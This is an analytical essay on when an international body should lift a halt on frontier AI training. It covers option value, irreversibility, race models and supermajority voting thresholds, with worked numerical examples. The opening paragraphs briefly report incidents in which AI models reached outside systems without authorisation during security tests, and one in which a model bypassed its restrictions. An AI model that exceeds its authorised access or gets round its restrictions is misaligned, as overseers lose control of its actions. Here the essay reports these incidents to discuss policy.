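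Anthropic paused some testing and training after three incidents, disclosed in July, in which its models reached outside systems without authorisation during security tests. It stopped its own tests briefly and outside organisations' cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. Reuters reported on 31 August that the outside tests had resumed with new safeguards. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that most of this training was running again by the end of August. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand, and others were waiting for an improved classifier, a program that flags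 dangerous behaviour.

These pauses were short, partial and easy to end, but they are weak evidence that a treaty would be easy to lift. Each company decided alone to pause, wrote its own conditions for restarting and had rivals who were still training. A worldwide halt removes the competitive pressure to restart, and no member can end it by itself.

A company can also change its own promises. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). States in a treaty would need each other's agreement to make a similar change.

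The pauses are more useful as examples of workable conditions. "Move this job to a system with better isolation" is a task that engineers can finish and inspectors can check. But such conditions address only known faults. OpenAI met its own requirements in August, then stopped training again in September when another model bypassed its restrictions.

### A temporary halt with permanent costs

Deaths during a halt are irreversible, even if a body lifts the halt exactly on time. Bostrom makes this the centre of his case against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks a superintelligent AI that shared human goals could cure disease and reverse ageing. The 62 million is an upper limit on the deaths a year's delay would cause, since even an excellent treatment takes time to test and distribute and won't save everyone.

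In the baseline example, these deaths are part of the 10 that one period of delay loses if training is safe. If inertia extends the halt beyond the planned period, the loss can grow much larger, up to the full 100 if the halt never ends.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch they would have 1,400, because everybody would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so people who care only about their expected years of life should accept any risk up to 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

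A voting body would not face that choice, because it could wait and launch later. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ of 2.5 percent before the launch and m₁ of about 0.07 percent after a successful one. Safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe, P, at a continuous rate r. Setting the gain from a little more safety work equal to the loss from deaths in the meantime gives his rule, which is to keep waiting as long as

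P × (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the rule allows a launch after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. If safety work halves the risk each year, the launch comes after 3.9 years, at a risk of 3.4 percent. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the rule favours launching at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little. Bostrom finds that long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and safety progress is slow but not too slow.

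The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that these results come from counting only people alive now. Bostrom says he has left future generations for later work, but Haggstrom thinks policymakers may take the results as advice anyway. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year, and the calculation also includes a value for humanity's survival that is ten times the value of all the extended lives of people now living. Launching at once is then right only if the risk is below about 2 percent, instead of 18.6 percent.

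Haggstrom also points out that the model measures how long and how well people live, but mostly leaves out what they want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 20 percent risk of everyone's death, or even 1 percent, for the chance of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. This objection is strong against a company that launches on its own authority, but weaker against an international body, which could at least claim to speak for its members' citizens.

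The results also depend on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence would extend the average remaining life to 60 years instead of 1,400, the acceptable risk in the same case falls from 18.6 to 6.4 percent. Medicine might also advance during a halt, partly with the help of existing models. Bostrom accepts that good treatments for ageing would make delay much less harmful. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence if people became confident that such treatments would arrive within five years.

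These replies do not eliminate the deaths, but they show that the harm from delay depends on contested assumptions about medicine and about whose lives count. Bostrom himself writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy.

### When a halt collapses

A halt can also end too soon, when one side breaks it. In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. They had signed no agreement to stop, and nobody inspected their test sites. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, days after announcing that it would, and the United States followed two weeks later. In October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever exploded, and more nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

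This moratorium failed completely, and two years passed before a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963. Because of that treaty, Barnett lists the moratorium among those that became permanent bans, but leaves out the failure. President Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

The recovery in 1963 shows that states can rebuild a halt after it fails. But both sides kept the weapons they had improved in the meantime, and states would likewise keep any AI models they trained before rebuilding a halt. A collapse could also be more dangerous than an orderly resumption, because states that expect the halt to fail will collect chips and plan large training runs in advance, then rush to start them when it does.

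In the baseline example, with an 80 percent probability of safety, resuming now is worth 40 and waiting to learn the truth is worth 72. Suppose the halt may collapse before the research is finished, and the rush afterwards would lower the probability of safety to 60 percent, making training worth −20. Waiting is then better than an orderly resumption now only if the chance of collapse is below about 35 percent.

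In a race between rivals, each side's option to wait depends on the others. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rivals will race even when they all expect the race to be ruinous. Suppose two countries are racing to deploy a new AI, and deployment has a 0.2 probability of causing a disaster that costs each of them 1,000. If there is no disaster, the country that deploys first gains 100 and the other gets nothing. A country that expects its rival to deploy has an expected payoff of −120 if it deploys first and −200 if its rival does, so it races. If the disaster would cost 10,000 instead, the expected payoffs are −1,920 and −2,000. Going first is still better by 80, because the expected cost of disaster is the same either way.

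Tan concludes that a worse potential catastrophe does not deter a race. In his model, it even widens the "suicide region", his term for the range of conditions in which countries deploy at an expected loss. He also thinks smaller disasters would fail as warnings, since the prize for coming first would remain.

The cancellation depends on the belief that the rival will deploy anyway. If the rival held back, a country that also held back would get 0 instead of −120. Tan says his model applies to a race already under way. He contrasts it with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that restraint can be stable before a race starts if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. A working halt is closer to their case. Tan's argument matters once members begin to suspect each other, because suspicion alone can make it rational to race.

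Coming second might also be less bad than Tan assumes, since he takes the second country's prize to be roughly zero. The economist Helen Weeds reached a different result in the real-options literature he builds on. She found in 2002 that rivals facing enough uncertainty may both hold back before they race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model in which the winner's advantage, W, can vary. A country that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W. A country that races accepts a safety level of 0.85, compared with 1 under a moratorium. If we treat 0.85 as the chance of avoiding disaster, and count disaster as 0, a country that breaks the moratorium can expect 0.85 at most. Two evenly matched countries that keep it can each expect 1 − W/2. Keeping the moratorium is then better whenever W is below 0.3, even if breaking it would guarantee victory. With W close to 1,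 as in Tan's model, breaking it may be better.

This suggests that members could make a halt more stable by agreeing to share the benefits of AI. Similarly, in Tan's model, the suicide region disappears if the parties share enough of the prize, or if whoever deploys an unsafe system is liable for a large enough share of the damage. Liability would be hard to enforce against a powerful state, and impossible after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, so sharing the prize looks more promising between governments.

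Fudenberg and Koh model two rival firms that develop AI and can pause or restart at any time, while safety research advances at a steady but slower pace. Whenever the better firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, only racing is stable, but if it is high, the firms slow down together without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

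Suppose that two firms' profits would grow by 5 percent a year if both raced, and that safety research advances at 40 percent of racing speed. If the firms slowed to keep pace with safety research, their profits would grow by 2 percent a year. Both would do better by slowing down if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 3 percent a year, but each might still race if it expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research makes restraint more likely but never rules out a race, however fast the research gets. The firms in their model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

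Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a new system can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break an understanding. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines a related problem in which each firm can stop only once, and permanently. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, racing for ever is never stable once further progress becomes too dangerous to be worth the extra profit. If firms find out slowly enough, they may race until disaster is certain, because neither expects its rival to notice its restraint in time. The same can happen if each firm thinks its rival may be reckless enough never to stop.

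Faster detection doesn't always help. When trust is moderate, a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore break an understanding between the firms that a large improvement would restore. For a halt on frontier training, a few announced visits a year might reassure nobody, whereas inspectors stationed at every large data centre could let each country see within days whether the others were still complying.

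## Setting the evidence bar when both choices are hard to undo

A body that doubts it could lift a halt later has to weigh two kinds of irreversibility. Climate economists have faced this problem since the early 1990s. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions before the damage is certain. But a power company can't recover the money it spends on equipment to cut emissions if the damage turns out to be small, which is a reason to wait.

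### Lasting damage and sunk costs

A society that expects to learn more might emit less today, to avoid damage it can't reverse, or spend less on pollution control, to avoid buying equipment it turns out not to need. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the tension between these two reasons. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which the pollutant never disappears. In that model, faster learning lowers initial emissions if pollution control has no sunk cost, but can raise or lower them if part of the cost is sunk.

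Pindyck's model shows how the two forces combine. Suppose a country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, each ton in the air does $20 of damage a year, and 2 percent of the stock decays annually. The country can end its emissions permanently for a sunk cost of $2 billion. At a discount rate of 4 percent, this would avoid $2.5 billion of expected damage, so by ordinary cost-benefit analysis the country should act now, for a gain of $0.5 billion. But the damage per ton fluctuates with a volatility of 20 percent, which makes the option to act later worth $0.78 billion. Because this exceeds the gain from acting now, the country should wait until the damage reaches $32 per ton, twice the $16 at which the policy would pay for itself.

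The factory had the same multiple of 2 at the same volatility and discount rate. The permanence of the damage, however, lowers the trigger, because it gives early action what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit". If the pollutant never decayed, his formula would give a trigger of about $21 instead of $32.

In all of Pindyck's models, more uncertainty means more delay. He says this is because adopting the policy commits society to a whole future path of lower emissions, whereas waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. He concedes that treating every cost of the policy as sunk may be extreme.

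The explanation also applies to the vote on resumption, with the roles reversed. When a halt is already in force, resuming is the large commitment and extending the halt for one more period is the small one. But this is true only if the body can end the halt when it wants to. If extending the halt might make it permanent, then extending it is a large commitment too.

Other work on the two irreversibilities doesn't settle which is stronger in general. In *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology*, Dijkstra and van Soest (2003) conclude from earlier studies that policy should become stricter or more lenient depending on which irreversibility matters more. They also report that the irreversibility of the damage made no difference in one of Kolstad's simulations of the greenhouse effect. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility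 Effect*, Saphores and Carr find no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small. A body voting on a halt therefore can't determine from theory alone whether to raise or lower the evidence bar, and has to use its own estimates.

### When staying put is best

In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) studied a firm that pays one cost to enter a market and another to leave it, while the price of its product moves at random. When an idle firm uses its option to enter, it gains an option to leave, and leaving gives it back the option to enter.

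Suppose it costs the firm 100 a year to operate, 500 to enter and 200 to leave, and that the interest rate is 4 percent. Entering makes sense only if the price is above 120, which covers the operating cost and the interest on the entry cost. Leaving makes sense only if the price is below 92, because the firm would rather lose up to 8 a year than pay 200 to stop. Dixit shows that uncertainty pushes the entry price above 120 and the exit price below 92. Between the two prices, a firm should stay as it is, whether idle or active. Economists call this *hysteresis*, and Dixit found it significant even when the sunk costs are small.

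The vote on frontier training has a similar range. In the baseline example, a body with a halt in force should resume only if the probability of safety is above 95.2 percent. A hypothetical second body, in a world where training has never stopped, has the same evidence and values, but imposing a halt would cost it 20 in idle data centres and broken contracts. By the same arithmetic, it should impose a halt only if the probability of safety is below 85.7 percent.

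At 90 percent, the first body should keep its halt, because waiting is worth 81 and resuming is worth 70. The second should let training continue, because a halt is worth 81 − 20, or 61, and continuing is worth 70. A body can therefore keep a halt in place without its members being irrational or captured by the agency that enforces it. A halt can also be worth keeping even if starting it was a mistake.

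### A halt that may never end

Hysteresis of this kind is reasonable, because the body could still change its decision if the evidence became strong enough. Critics fear a different kind of inertia, which would keep a halt in force even after research had shown that training was safe.

Let s be the probability that the body can never lift the halt if it doesn't do so in this vote. (In the staged trial, s stood for something else.) Resuming now is still worth 300p − 200, where p is the probability that training is safe. Waiting and learning was worth 90p, but the body can now use what it learns only with probability 1 − s, so waiting is worth 90(1 − s)p. Resuming now is better when

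p > 200 / (210 + 90s).

| Probability that the halt becomes permanent (s) | Value of waiting at p = 0.8 | Evidence bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 95.2% |
| 0.1 | 64.8 | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 78.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 66.7% |

At p = 0.8, resuming now is worth 40. A body that thinks there is an even chance the halt would become permanent should therefore resume, though it should wait if it is sure it could lift the halt later.

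The last row shows how far critics can lower the bar by appealing to inertia. If the halt is certain to become permanent, waiting has no value, and the vote is a choice between resuming now and never resuming. In that now-or-never choice, the bar is the break-even probability of 66.7 percent. Complete inertia removes the whole premium for waiting, but it doesn't by itself push the bar any lower. At p = 0.6, resuming has an expected value of −20, so a body that will never get another chance should still refuse.

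Delegates can also apply s to a temporary halt, by reading it as the share of the postponed gain that they expect to lose to inertia. Suppose the research succeeds in one period, but each later vote has only a one-in-ten chance of lifting the halt, and every period destroys a tenth of the remaining gain. The halt will eventually end, but by then safe training will be worth only 47 on average, instead of 90. That is as bad as a 47 percent chance of a permanent halt, and it puts the bar at 79.2 percent.

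Inertia also makes the bar depend on the total benefit of AI. When the halt is easy to lift, only the loss from one period's delay, c, affects the bar. When the halt may be permanent, that loss becomes c + s(G − c), where G is the whole gain from safe training. With s at 0.1 and a gain of 100, the bar is 91.3 percent. If the gain were 1,000 and the loss from one period's delay stayed at 10, the bar would be 64.7 percent. Advocates of resumption who mainly emphasize AI's potential benefits therefore have a much stronger argument if they can also show that the halt might become permanent.

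### Combining the parameters

Earlier calculations separately varied r (the chance of undoing a harmful resumption) and q (the chance that one period of waiting reveals the truth). The body can be wrong about r, q and s at once, so it needs a single formula that includes all three.

Start with what waiting costs if training is safe. The body loses 10 if it can lift the halt later and 100 if it can't, or 10 + 90s on average. If training is unsafe, resuming now has an expected loss of 200(1 − r). Waiting avoids this loss unless two things both happen: the halt can still be lifted, and the research has revealed nothing, so that the body resumes anyway. The chance of both is (1 − s)(1 − q). The odds of safety that the body needs before resuming now are therefore

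200(1 − r) × [1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)] to (10 + 90s).

This assumes that the body is confident enough to resume if it learns nothing while waiting, which is true in every row of the next table.

| Chance of undoing the harm (r) | Chance of learning the truth (q) | Chance of a permanent halt (s) | Evidence bar | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 95.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 90.9% | 50.0% |
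| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 90.9% | 66.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 78.4% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 64.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.7% | 50.0% |

In the last row, waiting loses 55 on average if training is safe. If it is unsafe, resuming now loses 100 on average, and waiting avoids 75 of that. Resuming therefore requires odds of at least 75 to 55 that training is safe, which is a probability of 57.7 percent.

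With an even chance on each parameter, the bar is only 7.7 points above break-even, compared with 28.5 points in the baseline. So the irreversibility argument can be valid and still raise the bar very little. A delegate who quotes 95 percent is assuming that resumption can't be undone, that research will succeed within one period and that the halt will be easy to lift.

The size of the catastrophe also affects the bar more here than in the baseline. Doubling the loss from 200 to 400 raised the baseline bar by only 2.4 points, because it was already near its maximum. In the last row, the same doubling raises the bar from 57.7 to 73.2 percent.

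### Which parameter matters most

For a body that starts from the baseline, the odds required are most sensitive to the chance of a permanent halt. An 11 percent chance doubles the expected loss from waiting, from 10 to 20, which halves the odds required from 20 to 1 to 10 to 1. Getting the same reduction from the other factors takes an even chance of undoing the harm, or a drop in the chance of learning the truth to one half. A delegate who wants a high bar therefore has reason to worry about even a small risk that the halt becomes permanent.

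At the other extreme, reversibility matters most, because inertia can never lower the bar below break-even, while a very high chance of undoing the harm lowers break-even as well.

Nobody can measure any of these parameters, but delegates can give a range for each and calculate the bar at the extremes. They only need to work out two combinations, because a higher r or s always lowers the bar, while a higher q raises it or leaves it unchanged. If the delegates agree that r is between 0 and 0.7 and that q and s are each between 0.1 and 0.5, the bar is between 38.6 and 85.3 percent. The range for s matches Barnett's guess about long AI restrictions, although he was guessing about a different event.

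That range is wide, but some delegates can decide without narrowing it. A delegate who puts the probability of safety at 90 percent should vote to resume on any of these estimates, and one who puts it at 30 percent should vote to wait. At 70 percent, the vote depends on the estimates, and r matters most. With the other two parameters at the middle of their ranges, raising r from 0 to 0.7 lowers the bar from 73 to 45 percent, while changing either of the others across its range moves the bar by only about 11 points.

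So these delegates should argue first about reversibility, especially whether governments could undo the worst outcomes. If governments could undo only the small harms in the earlier example, where the expected loss fell from 200 to 182, the effective r would be 0.09. Using 0.09 as the upper limit for r narrows the bar's range to 65.6–85.3 percent. A delegate at 60 percent, who couldn't have been sure how to vote before, should now vote to wait.

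The two extremes may also combine parameter values that are unlikely to occur together. A well-run body would probably be good at both restoring a halt and lifting one. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of undoing a harmful resumption and a 10 percent chance of getting stuck in a halt, while a badly run body has a 20 percent chance of undoing a harmful resumption and a 60 percent chance of getting stuck. If research always succeeds, the bar is 67.8 percent for the well-run body and 71.4 percent for the badly run one. The bars are close because competence makes both choices easier to undo, and the two effects on the bar largely cancel.

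Ranges are mainly useful when delegates disagree. A single delegate who is unsure about s can use the average value of s, because the value of waiting falls in proportion to s. It would be a mistake to assume the worst case for resumption and the best case for the halt in the name of caution.

### When the bar falls below break-even

All these calculations treat never resuming as worth 0. The bar can fall below break-even only if waiting is worth less than 0, which can happen only if the halt causes a loss that the body can't avoid by refusing to resume.

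Climate policy has an example. As the OECD chapter on quasi-option value notes, the damage from warming grows while governments postpone a decision, and a decision tree has to include this. During a halt, the corresponding harm might come from criminals who get better at using existing open-weight models, or from a country outside the halt that pulls ahead. Let h be the total expected harm of this kind. If resuming now would avoid it, the bar with full learning and no chance of undoing a harmful resumption becomes

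(200 − h) / (210 + 90s).

If h is 40, the bar is 76.2 percent when the halt is easy to lift, 62.7 percent when it has an even chance of becoming permanent, and 53.3 percent when it is certain to become permanent. The last two are below the break-even probability of 66.7 percent. In general, the bar is below break-even when h is more than 60(1 − s). Resuming at worse than break-even odds therefore makes sense only if the harm from the halt is more than 60 when the halt is easy to lift, but any harm is enough when the halt is certain to become permanent.

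Only harm that resumption would prevent belongs in h. Companies would keep running existing models after a vote to resume, so most of the danger from those models is the same either way. Advocates of resumption would have to show that stronger models would reduce the danger, for example by finding and fixing software flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. If stronger models would help only when they are safe, the benefit belongs in the gain from safe training, where it counts for less when the probability of safety is low.

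A stockpile of chips that makes later training more dangerous reduces the value of waiting, but it can't make waiting worth less than 0, because a body that discovers the danger can still refuse to resume. If the halt collapses, the body has no chance to refuse, so waiting can be worth less than 0. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a collapse, that the rush afterwards would reduce the probability of safety by a quarter. At break-even, an orderly resumption is worth 0 and a rushed one −50. If the halt holds, waiting is worth 60, so waiting is worth less than 0 overall only if the probability of a collapse is above about 55 percent.

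### Whether the argument proves too much

Every choice is irreversible in some sense, so a critic can say that an argument from irreversibility would block everything. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, accepts that every choice is irreversible in the sense that time runs in one direction. A person who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost those hours of work for good. If a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody can have the oil when they otherwise would have.

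But the calculation depends on how much the body expects to lose permanently, how much it would learn by waiting, and what it would give up by waiting, not on whether a choice is called irreversible. An afternoon spent playing tennis can't be undone either, but the loss is tiny. Sunstein similarly notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, yet nobody thinks it calls for special precautions.

A harder version of the objection concerns large changes that turned out well, such as the industrial revolution, which was hard to reverse. People in the eighteenth century could expect to learn little by delaying it to keep their options open, because nobody had a research programme that could have shown in a few years how industrialisation would turn out. So q was close to 0, and with q at 0 the bar is just the break-even probability. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*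 states more generally that we should probably act now when the action seems good if we don't expect to learn much that is relevant, or if the downsides of delay outweigh what we would learn.

Given this reply, the case for a halt depends on the research done during it. If that research produces no useful evidence about frontier training, defenders of the halt, like someone who wanted to delay the steam engine, need to show that the probability of safety is below the break-even level.

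Sunstein also warns that there may be irreversible losses on every side. Cutting the use of fossil fuels may lead to more nuclear power, which has lasting dangers of its own, and the money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered. After comparing the two sides, he still concludes that the irreversible losses from climate change justify the irreversible investments needed to limit it. Delegates also have to compare the irreversible losses on each side.

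He describes a second meaning of irreversibility that doesn't fit the formula. When people mourn an extinct species, they may mean that it was unique and that no amount of money is equivalent to it. Some delegates will feel this way about human extinction and may refuse to put a number on it. That could be a good reason for caution, but it is separate from option value because it would apply even if the body learned nothing by waiting.

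### The same reasoning against AI laws

Opponents of AI regulation also make real options arguments. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more, and that this freedom is valuable in a new and fast-changing market. A hasty law may solve the wrong problem. He adds that the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law and the courts.

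Option value favours waiting both to resume training and to pass AI laws, but by amounts that can be very different, so it is not simply an excuse for doing nothing. Suppose a bad AI law would cost 20, and repealing it would recover half of that. A good law would be worth 100, and delaying it for a year would lose 10. If the year would reveal which kind of law it was, legislators should pass it now if the probability that it is good is above 50 percent. If they could not wait, they should pass it at any probability above 9.1 percent. Rinehart is right that the option to wait raises the bar, but 50 percent is still well below the 95.2 percent needed to resume training in the baseline.

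His argument also leaves out Pindyck's sunk benefit. If AI does permanent damage while legislators wait, regulating later can't repair it. In the example, if a year without a good law would lose 50 instead of 10, the bar falls to 16.7 percent. Rinehart writes that for existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), "detection is more important than prevention". Relying on detection works only if it leaves enough time to act. A law that makes companies report dangerous test results might be the cheapest way to get that warning.

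Supporters of a halt also have to accept the option value argument when it counts against them. A treaty to stop frontier training is much harder to repeal than a reporting law, so the risk of getting stuck with the treaty is a reason to wait for better evidence before signing it.

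## From the evidence bar to a voting threshold

The voting threshold matters only when delegates disagree. If all delegates apply the same evidence bar and agree about the evidence, a simple majority rule and a unanimity rule both lift the halt exactly when the evidence meets the bar. A body with an evidence bar of 95 percent therefore doesn't need 95 percent of its members to vote for resumption.

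### Counting the option value twice

Suppose the delegates share the values in the baseline example but read the evidence differently, and a quarter of them always put the odds of safety at a tenth of the median delegate's odds or less. Delegates who count the value of waiting vote yes only if they put the odds of safety at 20 to 1 or better, which is the 95.2 percent bar.

Under simple majority, a motion to resume passes when the median delegate reaches 20 to 1. Under a three-quarters rule, it passes only when all but the most doubtful quarter of delegates have reached 20 to 1, and by then the median delegate is at 200 to 1, or 99.5 percent. The delegates have already allowed for the value of waiting, so requiring three-quarters counts it twice, which is the same mistake as adding option value to a sum that already includes learning.

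If the delegates ignore the value of waiting, they vote yes at the break-even odds of 2 to 1. A simple majority rule then lifts the halt when the median delegate is only 66.7 percent confident, which is much too early. A supermajority rule can compensate for this. Requiring three-quarters of the vote delays resumption until the median delegate's odds reach 20 to 1, which happens to be the right bar.

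But the match depends on how much the delegates disagree. If the doubtful quarter gave half the median delegate's odds instead of a tenth, the three-quarters rule would lift the halt at median odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. How much delegates disagree has no fixed relation to how much they would gain by waiting, so no threshold can replace a given evidence bar in all circumstances. The threshold may also need to add only a small margin above break-even. With an even chance on each of the three parameters in the combined table, that margin was 7.7 points.

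A supermajority rule is therefore justified only if there is reason to think delegates will ignore the value of waiting when they vote. They might be short-sighted, represent states with so much to gain or lose immediately that nothing else affects their votes, or expect the other delegates to lift the halt soon whatever they do themselves. Economists have modelled the last two.

### Voters who learn their own interests

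Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study a group that can adopt an irreversible project now, one period later, or never. In the main version of their model, each member has an even chance of benefiting from the project in any period. A member who benefits receives 1, and every member pays the same cost, k, whether they benefit or not. Members know whether they would benefit now. If the group waits, they learn before the second vote whether they would benefit in the second period.

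If the first vote were final, a member who benefits now would expect 1.5 − 2k over the two periods, and a member who doesn't would expect 0.5 − 2k. Everyone would support a project if k were below 0.25 and oppose it if k were above 0.75. Between those values, only members who benefit now would support it. If k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, simple majority is the best rule for a final vote. When the group can wait, the best threshold rises to between 7/11 and 2/3, or 63.6 to 66.7 percent.

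Part of the reason is that the threshold changes how members vote. Consider a group of three and a project that costs 0.15, when two members would not benefit this period. Each of those two expects 0.2 from adopting it now. Under simple majority, the project has an even chance of passing next period, and it is more likely to pass if they would benefit, so waiting is worth 0.3 to each of them and they vote no. Under unanimity, the project would pass next period only if all three benefited, which has a one-in-eight chance. Waiting is then worth only about 0.11, so they vote yes. The group therefore adopts the project at once under unanimity but postpones it under simple majority. A higher threshold can make voters more willing to act early because they expect to be less likely to get another chance.

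Simple majority has the opposite fault when the project is bad. Suppose a very large group considers a project that costs 0.8. A member who benefits now expects to lose 0.1 if the group adopts it. If the group waits, the project has about an even chance of passing next period, when that member may not benefit at all, so the member expects to lose 0.15. The member therefore votes for a project that is bad even for its supporters, to get at least one good period. Under a two-thirds rule, a group this large would almost never pass the project later, so the member can safely vote no.

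The same example shows how a group can be worse off for having the option to wait. If the vote were final, everybody would reject the project and lose nothing. With the option to wait and a simple majority rule, the average member loses about 0.375. This can't happen to a lone decision-maker, who can always ignore the option, but members of a group have to allow for what the others may do with it.

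Messner and Polborn's formulas give an average gain of 0.1875 per member, across all possible costs, when a very large group takes a final vote. If members can wait, the gain falls to 0.104 under simple majority, but a two-thirds rule restores nearly all of it. In any group of more than five, even the best single threshold leaves members slightly worse off with the option to wait than with a final vote. Simple majority is the best rule for a final vote, but with the option to wait it is the worst, behind even unanimity.

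These results don't justify a two-thirds rule for lifting a halt. The members in the model learn only about their own interests and know the project's cost from the start, so no research finding can reveal that a project they thought bad is good for everybody. A high threshold helps them by making later adoption unlikely, and they lose little because they would have learned little of common interest. In the baseline example, by contrast, the value of waiting comes entirely from being able to resume after research has shown that training is safe, and a rule that makes resumption unlikely would eliminate that value.

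Two other features of the model limit its use here. The best threshold moves back towards simple majority as members' interests become more stable, and a state with large AI companies this year will probably still have them next year. Members in the model also can't pay each other, whereas states negotiating over a halt can offer each other money, chips or access to AI models. Messner and Polborn note that if members could pay each other and everyone's interests were visible, any majority rule would lead to the efficient decision.

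### One half plus the option value

*Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) models a large electorate that votes repeatedly, with no final period. At each vote it chooses between remaining, which it can reconsider at the next vote, and leaving, which is permanent. For a body overseeing a halt, remaining corresponds to prolonging the halt, and leaving corresponds to resuming training. Remaining gives every voter a payoff of ½ per period. Leaving gives a payoff of 1 to those who gain in that period and 0 to those who lose, and the share who gain changes at random from one period to the next.

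If the electorate could reverse either choice, it should leave whenever more than half of its voters would gain. Because leaving is permanent, the best cutoff is higher:

best cutoff = ½ + option value of the reversible choice.

Let x be the cutoff, p the share who gain, and d the weight that voters put on the next period compared with this one. The option value is d times the expected advantage of being free to remain next time, so

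x − ½ = d × E[max(0, x − p)].

If the share who gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the expected value on the right is x²/2. The equation becomes dx² − 2x + 1 = 0, and its relevant solution is

x = (1 − √(1 − d)) / d.

| Weight on the next period (d) | Best voting threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 76% |
| 0.99 | 91% |

The best threshold depends on how often the body votes. With monthly rather than yearly votes, d is closer to 1 and the best threshold is higher, provided that the states' interests change from month to month.

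Every voter in this model knows the option value, which is 0.19 at d = 0.8. But someone who gains from leaving gets ½ more this period than they would from remaining, so 0.19 isn't enough to change their vote. Those who lose from leaving would vote to remain anyway. The vote count therefore reflects only who gains this period, and the 69 percent threshold accounts for the option value.

Requiring a supermajority would be double counting if the stakes were less extreme. If the voters' gains were spread evenly on both sides of the average, the median voter would gain the average amount. A simple majority of voters who counted the 0.19 would then leave at the right time, and a higher threshold would make them wait too long. Moldovanu and Rosar accordingly say their analysis applies when the median voter prefers more extreme decisions than a planner who weighs everyone's interests.

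The value of waiting is double counted only if delegates act on it when they vote, so it isn't enough that they know about it. The delegate in the baseline example acts on it by choosing to wait despite being 80 percent confident of safety, but a state that expects an enormous commercial or military gain from resuming this year may not.

### When too low a threshold costs more

In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, d is 0.9 and on average only 43 percent of voters gain from leaving in any period. Every voter, including those who gain now, would rather remain forever than leave. But whether they vote to remain depends on how they expect the others to vote.

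If voters expect the electorate never to leave, the future advantage of remaining is 0.64. Current winners would gain only 0.5 by leaving, so even they vote to remain. If voters instead expect a simple majority to vote for immediate gains, they expect the electorate to leave soon anyway, and the future advantage of remaining is only 0.31. Current winners then vote to leave, which fulfils the expectation. By Moldovanu and Rosar's formula, a threshold above about 78 percent prevents this self-fulfilling exit, because it delays the likely departure enough that current winners prefer to remain.

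A similar fear could affect a vote on frontier training. Delegates who expect the halt to end next year, whatever the research shows, gain little by keeping it until then and may prefer to let their own companies start training at once. A high threshold would make that expectation less plausible.

Setting the threshold too low can do much more harm than setting it too high. If remaining is best in the long run, the loss from too low a threshold can grow without limit as d approaches 1. The loss from too high a threshold when leaving is usually beneficial stays below 1, the most a voter can receive in a single period. It stays low because some current losers start to vote for a beneficial change when they see that it might otherwise take many years.

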